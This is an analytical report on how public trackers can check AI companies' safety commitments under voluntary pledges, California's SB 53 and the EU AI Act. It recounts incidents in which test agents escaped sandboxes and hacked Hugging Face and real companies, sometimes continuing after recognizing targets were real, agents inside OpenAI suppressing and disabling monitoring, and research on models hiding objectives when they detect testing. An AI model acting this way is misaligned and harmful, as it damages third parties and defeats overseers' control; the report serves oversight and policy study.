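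Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. A company earned a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses so that each company controlled the evidence about itself. The indicator "empower trust and safety teams" was vague, so they made it more specific by requiring a company to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

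OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits the other results. Three companies earned two of the three points and the other two must have earned one each, which makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

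A score of zero may mean that a company kept its promise privately, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies therefore didn't necessarily break 47% of their promises. If every zero counts as unknown, the calculated compliance rate ranges from 53% to 100%.

Even the lower figure may be too high. Eight companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images because they don't make models that produce any. Meta earned a point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed what companies did, since some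 would have tested their models anyway.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they agreed on 75.6%. All four authors discussed the other 117 until they agreed on a score. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies published. Some commitments also didn't suit every company that signed. For example, a promise to protect model weights means little for a company that largely doesn't develop models.

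### Labels for contested breaches

Public evidence rarely settles whether a company broke its own rules, so a tracker needs more detail than the single status "Disputed". It is safest to change the status only in response to a public event, so that it never depends on which side the tracker's operator finds more convincing.

| Label | When to use it | Example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | A named party has identified the clause, the model and the evidence | The claim about the "Critical" threshold, unless the operator finds a reply from OpenAI |
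| Answered | The company has responded publicly | The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers |
| Under investigation | An authority has confirmed that it is investigating this conduct | The attack on Hugging Face, with a note that the state has since sued |
| Decided | A court or regulator has made a finding, or the company has admitted a breach | None of the cases above |

An allegation should appear only if it meets the first test. Otherwise, anyone could damage a company's record by complaining that it was "unsafe". An "Answered" row should quote the reply, because some replies are more informative than others. In February, OpenAI identified the condition it thought GPT-5.3-Codex didn't meet. In September, it expressed confidence and described how its two frameworks fit together, but didn't explain where readers could find an estimate for loss of control.

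The "Under investigation" label needs a strict rule. The California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex, so the absence of this label doesn't mean that nobody is investigating. General statements don't justify the label. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and, separately, broader monitoring of the industry. The November lawsuit also concerns that attack, and the caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law. Neither dispute over OpenAI's model releases should therefore move beyond "Answered".

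A "Decided" row should give the outcome and whether an appeal is pending. If a company settles without admitting anything, the row should show that the case ended without anyone establishing a breach. Revising a framework doesn't resolve an earlier case, so adding the autonomy condition to OpenAI's next version wouldn't change the label for GPT-5.3-Codex.

When a framework's wording is unclear, the operator should publish both readings and the facts needed to check compliance under each. Always accepting the company's interpretation would reward careless drafting, but the operator shouldn't always reject it either, because then every unclear sentence would lead to an accusation.

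### Why precise promises are easier to break

xAI's MASK limit was a good promise in one respect, because anyone with the test score could check it. That also made the alleged breach easy to find. If xAI had promised only to deploy models with "acceptable" honesty, a score of 71.9% would have proved nothing. A tracker that ranks companies by their number of breaches can therefore penalize those that make the clearest promises.

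An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Company A makes ten precise promises, breaks one, and outsiders can check all ten. Company B makes ten vague promises and breaks five, but outsiders can check only one in ten. If B is equally likely to break the promises that outsiders can and can't check, the expected numbers of visible breaches are:

Company A: 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1

Company B: 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

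Company B looks twice as good as Company A even though it breaks five times as many promises. Dividing by the number of promises that outsiders can check would correct this on average, giving 10% for A and 50% for B. But outsiders can check only one of B's promises, so B's row would show either no breaches or one, which is too little evidence for a percentage. The tracker should therefore also show how many promises outsiders can't check. Counts of allegations are also biased because watchdogs pay more attention to some companies than to others.

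Companies can also keep their detailed promises out of the legally binding document. Model Republic accuses Anthropic of this, saying its compliance framework is significantly thinner than its voluntary policy and has risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. It argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The documents can't prove that motive, but Anthropic does have an incentive to make the framework easy to pass. Fines are probably only a small part of that incentive. Model Republic puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion early in 2026, which would make the maximum fine for one violation less than half an hour's revenue. A public accusation of breaking the law may worry a company more.

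Model Republic would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in financial accounting. It also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's flexibility as a possible strength because AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define best practices. A more modest change would let companies choose their safeguards but require clearer wording. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. If OpenAI had named a test for long-range autonomy in its framework and stated whether the safeguards depended on the result, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have left much less to argue about.

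## What regulators collect, publish and keep confidential

Even a clearly worded promise is hard to check without access to the evidence. Some of the records that California and the EU require are public, while others go only to a regulator. Companies usually keep their detailed test results internal.

| Subject | Public | Given only to a regulator | Held only by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models (California) | Safety framework and transparency report | Nothing routinely | Full test results; passages redacted from public documents |
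| Use of models inside the company (California) | The framework's account of how the company manages this risk | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The full assessments |
| Critical safety incidents (California) | From 2027, an anonymized yearly report by the state | Companies' incident reports | Logs, and records of incidents outside the legal definition |
| Employees' warnings (California) | From 2027, an anonymized yearly report by the state | Employees' reports to the Attorney General | Anonymous reports made through the company's own channel |
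| Code of Practice (EU) | List of signatories; summaries of frameworks where the Code calls for them | Full frameworks, updates and changelogs; reports on individual models | Underlying test data, unless the AI Office asks for it |
| Models with systemic risk (EU) | The list that the AI Act calls for | Companies' notifications that a model qualifies | Detailed records of training compute |

A regulator may still obtain the records in the last column. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that redacts a public document must keep the removed text for five years, so the Attorney General could request it long after the model's release.

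### California's confidential reports

California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and developers' summaries of risk from internal use. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can submit both and members of the public can report incidents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to include the cause or what the developer has fixed. The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review one from a member of the public.

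The summaries of internal risk are even harder for outsiders to track. A company can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the office, so an outsider can't tell when a summary is due or whether it arrived. Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments, but legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

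From 2027, the state must produce two yearly reports based on confidential material. The Office of Emergency Services will report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will report on warnings from employees who work on the risk of such incidents. Both offices must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

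The statute requires these reports to go to the Legislature and the Governor but doesn't expressly require either office to post them. The state keeps an online list of the reports its agencies owe, with space for a filing date and a link, so that is the best place to look. In that list, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the incident report, and its *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the same date for the employee report. A tracker could give the two offices their own rows, since they also have legal deadlines.

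An anonymized total can still be useful. Suppose outsiders know of five incidents in a year that seem to meet the legal definition, and the state's report counts three. At least two of the five are missing from the count, perhaps because a company didn't report them or the office decided they didn't qualify. If the report counts eight, at least three incidents never became public. But in neither case could a tracker use the total to identify which company's entry to change.

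The number of reported incidents could also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of state reporting, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to report to California. If the office uses this power, some incidents may be missing from the state's figures.

### The EU's lists and the documents behind them

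The European Commission has published a list of the Code of Practice's signatories since August 2025. The list helps dashboard operators work out which promises apply to a company, but they have to record which chapters the company signed, not just whether it signed. xAI, for instance, initially signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in some other way that it met the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

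A list of models with systemic risk would be more valuable, because a tracker could use it to replace many "coverage unknown" entries without estimating anyone's training compute. The AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the test for systemic risk, and requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, the list may not explain why each model is on it.

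| Record | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's reporting portal | Open |
| Incident reports and summaries of internal risk in California | Required since January; outsiders can't see who has filed |
| California's yearly reports on incidents and employees' warnings | Not yet due |
| List of signatories to the EU Code | Public |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | Required by the Act; publication not confirmed |
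| Frameworks and updates sent to the AI Office | Required of signatories; outsiders can't see who has filed |

The AI Office may have trouble checking what it receives. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If they are right, the documents companies send to regulators are not much more reliable than the ones they publish.

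### Reasons for confidentiality

California's legislators justify the secrecy by finding that publishing incident reports, assessments of internal risk or employees' reports could endanger the public or make an incident harder to handle. This is convincing for a report that describes how a model escaped from a test environment, at least until the company has fixed the weakness. The secrecy also prevents outsiders who track compliance from matching the failure to a particular promise in the company's framework. Publishing the report after the fix would largely solve this problem, but the statute doesn't provide for it.

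Companies also want to protect trade secrets. In its lawsuit against California's training-data law, xAI argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument is weaker for a plain description of an accident than for a list of data sources, but outsiders can't test it in either case without seeing the secret. A tracker can only record that a company redacted something and quote its explanation.

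Another common argument for confidentiality is that companies report problems more candidly when the public can't read the reports. This argument matters most for near misses, which a company could often keep to itself. California's legislators don't give this reason in their findings, and SB 53 covers few near misses. If the argument holds, confidentiality helps the state learn more about the industry as a whole, but a tracker can't attribute any of that information to a particular company.

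None of these reasons is a strong objection to publishing receipts. A state could list the date on which each large developer sent its latest summary of internal risk, and the schedule the developer had chosen, without releasing the contents. Because developers send these summaries regularly, a receipt would not reveal whether anything had gone wrong. Receipts would work less well for incident reports, since the filing date would reveal that there had been an incident.

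### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

The Hugging Face incident shows how much can stay outside the public record. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face and accessed five customer datasets. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

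OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It announced the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to the state under SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) concludes that the law didn't cover it. That seems right for the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm, because nobody is known to have been injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

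The fourth kind, deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring, is less certain to apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but California would have to show that they deceived the company to do so, and that this materially raised catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills.

SB 53 is relevant to the incident even if no report was due, because the law requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that models used internally circumvent oversight. If OpenAI broke its own rules for such tests, California could fine it.

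The official response came in several steps:

- In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.
- In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill that the governor had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).
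- The same month, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident, and on 30 September served a subpoena on OpenAI.
- On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The lawsuit has already made some information public. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are correct and count the same kind of event, a tracker that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have missed at least two thirds of the incidents. Many of the 80 may also fall outside SB 53's narrow definition, so the state's 2027 report may omit them too.

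OpenAI acknowledged more to the state than to the public, which gives some support to the argument about candour. But it did so during a formal investigation, not in a voluntary report. The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The office says the company responded to the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

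OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

### Recording the lawsuit in a tracker

The complaint's caption cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, and neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53. SB 53 might still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. An operator should therefore read the individual claims before linking the case to an SB 53 row.

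Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. These allegations partly overlap with SB 53, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding, and a statement about test security isn't necessarily about catastrophic risk.

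The remedies may help explain why Bonta chose the other laws. SB 53 provides for fines but doesn't mention court orders to change a company's conduct. In this case, the state wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger to the public and give up any resulting profits. It also seeks fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

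The tracker's "Under investigation" row for the incident should give the date of the lawsuit and the laws it cites, attribute the figure of more than 80 incidents to the complaint, and link to OpenAI's reply.

The operator also needs a way to record whether OpenAI sent the state an incident report. "Not found" would be unfair, because outsiders couldn't find a confidential report even if it existed. "Coverage unknown" is right for the July attack, since the attack may not have met the definition. But it would be wrong for summaries of internal risk assessments, which every large developer clearly owes if it has carried out any. A seventh status, "not publicly checkable", would describe those summaries more accurately than the existing six.

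Boone writes that in early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This seems closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident than the July attack does, because the agents interfered with monitoring. If it met the full definition, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to the state, and the public has no way to check whether it did.

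### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission has also been asking about the July attack and about incidents in which Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests. It sent both companies requests for information in October. According to Uuk, by late November it had asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

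Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not confirmed those plans. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

A tracker should therefore label both companies "Information requested" and change the label to "Under investigation" only when the Commission announces proceedings. Regulators send questions to many companies that they never investigate. The copyright questions in August, for example, went to more than 30 companies. A company isn't necessarily in more trouble than the other recipients because its name became public.

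It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' models were undergoing tests when they attacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument that the research exemption applies has some merit if the models were purely experimental. It is weaker if a company tested a version of a model it was already selling in Europe, because the Act's duties would apply to that model anyway.

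If the Commission finds a breach, it can impose a much larger fine than California could for one violation of SB 53. But a request for information does not mean that the Commission has found a breach. The companies' replies are not public, and outsiders will probably learn little about them until the Commission publishes a decision.

### What happened to government algorithm registers

California hasn't yet issued its first yearly reports, so their quality can't be judged yet. The closest evidence on how official records develop comes from algorithm registers, which are public databases describing the algorithms governments use. These registers cover a different subject from SB 53, but they similarly depend on people submitting entries, filling in every field and keeping the entries current.

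*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examines two German platforms. One, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), describes AI systems in public administration. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), covers 1,305 AI projects in research, industry and other fields. The researchers turned an existing proposal for a national register into checklists and marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or, where an outsider can't tell, "no access".

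The marketplace opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use. By May 2026 it had 115 in use and 205 that were still in planning or being phased out, so active systems made up about 36% of the total. (A footnote in the paper gives the share as two thirds, which doesn't fit those counts.) Participation is voluntary and nobody has published how many systems should be listed, so the growth from 46 to 115, though encouraging, could mean that agencies became more open or just that they began using more AI.

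Many of the entries also lacked the most important information. The marketplace has fields for data protection impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's privacy, but these were empty for every system the researchers analyzed, with no explanation. The other platform published nothing about how risky its systems were. This omission is less serious than it sounds, because the platform exists mainly to promote AI research and innovation, and the researchers judged it by the standards of a public register.

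The researchers couldn't find out whether agencies updated their entries every few months, added new systems soon after starting to use them, or had to revise an entry after a major change. A register can look complete but still describe systems as they were a year earlier. The proposal behind the checklists would address this by time-stamping every entry and keeping old versions.

The researchers' charts give every item equal space, so a missing logo takes up as much room as missing information about a system's effect on fundamental rights. The researchers acknowledge this, and it is a good reason to pay more attention to the specific gaps than to the overall pattern.

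The Netherlands is another example. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Yet Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the register made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and how they managed its risks. SB 53's confidential summaries could have a similar effect inside companies, though outsiders would have trouble measuring it.

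Compulsory registration should reduce the number of missing entries, but it doesn't guarantee that the public can see every entry. The AI Act requires a public EU database of high-risk AI systems, with a non-public section for those used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A completeness rate calculated from the public section alone would omit some of the most sensitive systems.

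### What New York's regulator will publish

New York will be the next test of whether official records can be more useful to outsiders. When the state's frontier AI law was signed in December 2025, the governor's office said a new office within the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue yearly reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the first report will not appear soon.

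| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who reports on the industry | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Subject of the yearly reports | Critical safety incidents and employees' warnings | The office's work on large developers; details still to be seen |
| Companies named | No | Not established |

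CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several AI laws and pledges, reports the 72-hour deadline. New York's regulator should hear about most incidents sooner than California's, but this helps a tracker only if the regulator then publishes something. CSIS also lists New York's law as one of the few without whistleblower protections. The state may therefore receive fewer warnings from employees, which makes its own assessments of developers more important.

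Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's law as a way to produce evidence for future policy, and want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. That can happen without naming companies publicly, but a compliance tracker needs names, at least to show who is covered and who has filed on time. If New York's office publishes those facts, it could settle questions that outsiders now answer by estimating compute and revenue. If its reports are as anonymous as California's, trackers can compare the two states' totals, but any difference could simply reflect different definitions of an incident.

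## What compliance records can show about safety

Suppose a tracker shows "met" in every row for one company because its framework, transparency reports and training-data summaries all appeared on time and contain every required item. To conclude from this that the company develops its models safely, a bank choosing an AI supplier would also have to assume that the documents are accurate, the company follows them, the measures they describe work, and those measures cover the risks that matter.

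### The four premises

| Premise | What outsiders can check | What they usually can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The documents are accurate | Whether a company's documents contradict each other | Whether a published summary matches the internal results |
| The company follows them | Promises that leave public evidence, such as a deadline or a limit on a public test score | Internal promises, such as monitoring how staff use a model |
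| The measures work | Failures that become public | Whether a safeguard would stop an attack that nobody has tried |
| The measures cover the risks that matter | Whether a framework addresses each topic on the statute's list | Whether the list omits a serious risk |

Public tracking is most useful for checking whether a company follows its documents and least useful for checking whether its measures work. Small doubts about each premise also add up. If the bank is 90% sure of each of the four premises (an invented figure) and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It could be as low as 60% if no two premises ever fail together, or as high as 90% if all four always fail together. Some overlap between failures is likely, because a company that publishes careless reports may also neglect its safeguards. A company can also be safe when a premise fails, for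 example because it does more in private than it promises.

A document can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with a confidential version of the report that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement may well have been correct, but readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

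Coverage is easier to check, because an operator can compare a framework with California's ten topics. But those topics concern catastrophic risks, so a framework could cover them all and do nothing about smaller harms that happen every week. It could also miss dangers that nobody has identified yet. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded had no process for finding such dangers.

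### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues describe three "disclosure fallacies" in training-data laws, each a gap between what lawmakers hope disclosure will achieve and what it can achieve. Because they wrote about data, the fallacies may not fully apply to safety documents.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. Checking whether a dataset represents the population fairly takes a large random sample of it, or the whole dataset, but the disclosure laws require only descriptions. Even a representative dataset wouldn't guarantee an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training. Safety documents have a similar gap. SB 53 requires a summary of each risk assessment, but an expert judging the assessment would want the test conditions, raw results and failed attempts. The gap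 is somewhat narrower than for data, because a safety framework addresses the risk directly.

The enforcement gap concerns both whether companies disclose anything and whether what they disclose is true. Shen and colleagues draw on evidence from American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's training-data law is weaker still because the penalty is probably at most $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books could face a much more expensive lawsuit, so it may rationally prefer to risk the penalty.

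SB 53 does better on the first part because it has a named enforcer and much larger fines. The second part applies almost unchanged to safety documents, since most of the evidence is inside the company. A developer that describes a serious weakness also gives future plaintiffs something to quote. But outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, whereas they can't reconstruct a secret dataset.

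The impact gap is the gap between publishing information and changing what companies do. For a disclosure to change a company's behavior, readers have to understand it, have an alternative and act on what they learn. American home buyers can face 50 different disclosure forms, but these haven't stopped predatory lending. When sesame became an allergen that labels had to declare, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for over-reporting. With training data, the main obstacle is that customers who object have few alternatives, because most leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can.

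Customers' choices matter even less for catastrophic risks, because the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be customers of the company whose model was used. Safety disclosures therefore depend more on the intermediaries that Shen and colleagues recommend supporting, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits. The sesame problem could also reappear if a developer rated every new model "High" to be on the safe side. That would do no harm if stronger safeguards followed, but readers could no longer use the rating to identify dangerous models.

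### Claims that behavioural tests can't establish

Even an honest, complete system card relies mostly on evidence from observing how a model behaves. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such evidence can't establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. Better behavioural tests don't solve this problem if the model can still tell that it is being tested.

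A calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance of a hidden objective is:

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

If the test catches half of such models (q = 0.5), the chance falls to about 5%. If it catches only one in 20 (q = 0.95), the chance falls only to about 9.5%, so a pass provides almost no evidence. "Cannot verify" is therefore right, though a test can still provide some evidence. But nobody knows q for a capable model that may recognize tests.

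Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a dangerous capability, or for measuring bias and robustness within stated limits. To check for hidden objectives, they also want evidence from inside the model. They cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experiment required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.

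They give SB 53 their worst rating for the gap between the evidence needed to support its claims and the access independent evaluators have. That is a judgment about verification and doesn't mean that companies are breaking the law. SB 53 requires developers to describe and summarize their assessments, which they can do without proving that a hidden objective is absent. A tracker that shortened "We found no evidence of sabotage" to "no sabotage" would overstate the company's finding, because the company reported only what its search turned up.

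### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether good records indicate safe development. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a fictional company's computers to retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by the security lab Irregular had left the connection open. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

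| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analyzed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and took data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials | Repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation |
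| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after realizing that the target was real |

Anthropic had a good publication record at the time. It had published a framework for SB 53 before the law took effect, and it regularly publishes long system cards. But these publications would not have warned a reader about the misalignment. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, so the third premise failed. The fourth failed too, because the company had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Whether Anthropic kept to its framework is a separate question, since a company can run every test it promised and still miss a problem that none of them was designed to find.

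The incidents also show why accuracy is hard to judge from one document. Anthropic's July report was prompt and detailed, but its main explanation was wrong. In it, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Stronger hints that the target was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should have been more careful about inferring what the models believed from what they wrote.

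Meta and Google had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed one on 6 August, after The Information had reported it (Fortune, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). Google confirmed three on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that these three happened in May and that Irregular says it notified all the relevant companies in late July. Google's model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

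A table of publicly known incidents in Irregular's tests would have changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 31 July | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 August | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 September | 4 | 1 | 3 |

On 31 July Anthropic looked like the least safe of the three because it had searched its records and published the results. Google's incidents had already happened by then. The table later changed because of further searching and journalists' work, so the counts partly measure how hard people looked and how much the companies disclosed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions on their own.

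The counts would be hard to compare even with full disclosure, because the incidents share a cause and the numbers depend partly on how often each company used Irregular. A developer that never hired the firm would have a zero in this table, whatever its models were like. OpenAI says its models reached the internet in Irregular's tests too. Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500, but Sabin gives no total for Google, and WUWM (2026) reports that Meta wouldn't provide more detail about what its model did.

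The totals also depend on which incidents are counted. The table leaves out tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked real systems. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in those tests, so the cause was different. Including the institute's incident with Mythos 5 would raise Anthropic's total to five.

Safety frameworks may still be useful, since nobody knows how many incidents these companies would have had without them. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, and Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of those models would have blocked its three main incidents. That is the company's own finding, but it is plausible, because the company had switched the safeguards off to measure what the models could do. The incidents do show that a company can publish a framework and detailed system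 cards without having its models under control.

### Evidence that tracking changes what companies do

Tracking compliance has benefits even if the records can't fully establish that a developer is safe. It exposes missing documents, such as the training-data summaries that six leading developers hadn't published as of January. All six have since published some, although the start of EU enforcement is at least as likely an explanation as tracking. Tracking also preserves the wording of promises that California can enforce, which makes it harder for a company to dispute later what it promised.

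It is harder to establish whether tracking also changes companies' behaviour. The best evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer scored highest in 2025, and Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs had risen from 25 points in 2023 to 66. In the 2024 edition, about half of the points for AI21 Labs and Writer came from information they hadn't previously published. These disclosures are fairly strong evidence of an effect, because the companies wrote them for the index. Some companies also created internal processes for preparing their reports.

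The evidence for IBM is weaker. Its top score includes six disclosures that no other company made, but a high score doesn't by itself show improvement. IBM and Writer were not among the ten companies in the first edition, so neither has a score from before the index existed.

Other explanations are possible. All three companies sell mainly to businesses, which may demand documentation before they buy. Companies that write their own reports also score higher, though they may be writing them in response to the index. AI21 Labs started near the bottom, where scores are more likely to rise than fall, but its 41-point gain is too large for that to be the main reason. The questions also changed in 2025, so any comparison across all three editions is uncertain.

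Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but took the last two places in 2025. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wan and colleagues scored all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking might bring the worst performers up to the average and do little else.

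The index probably led some companies to disclose more, at least in 2024. The evidence that this effect lasts is weaker, and none of the evidence shows that the companies' models became safer. The people running a tracker could test its influence by choosing a set of indicators, announcing a random half a year in advance, and keeping the rest private. If disclosure improved more on the announced half, tracking would be the likely cause.

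### Outside audits and assessors inside companies

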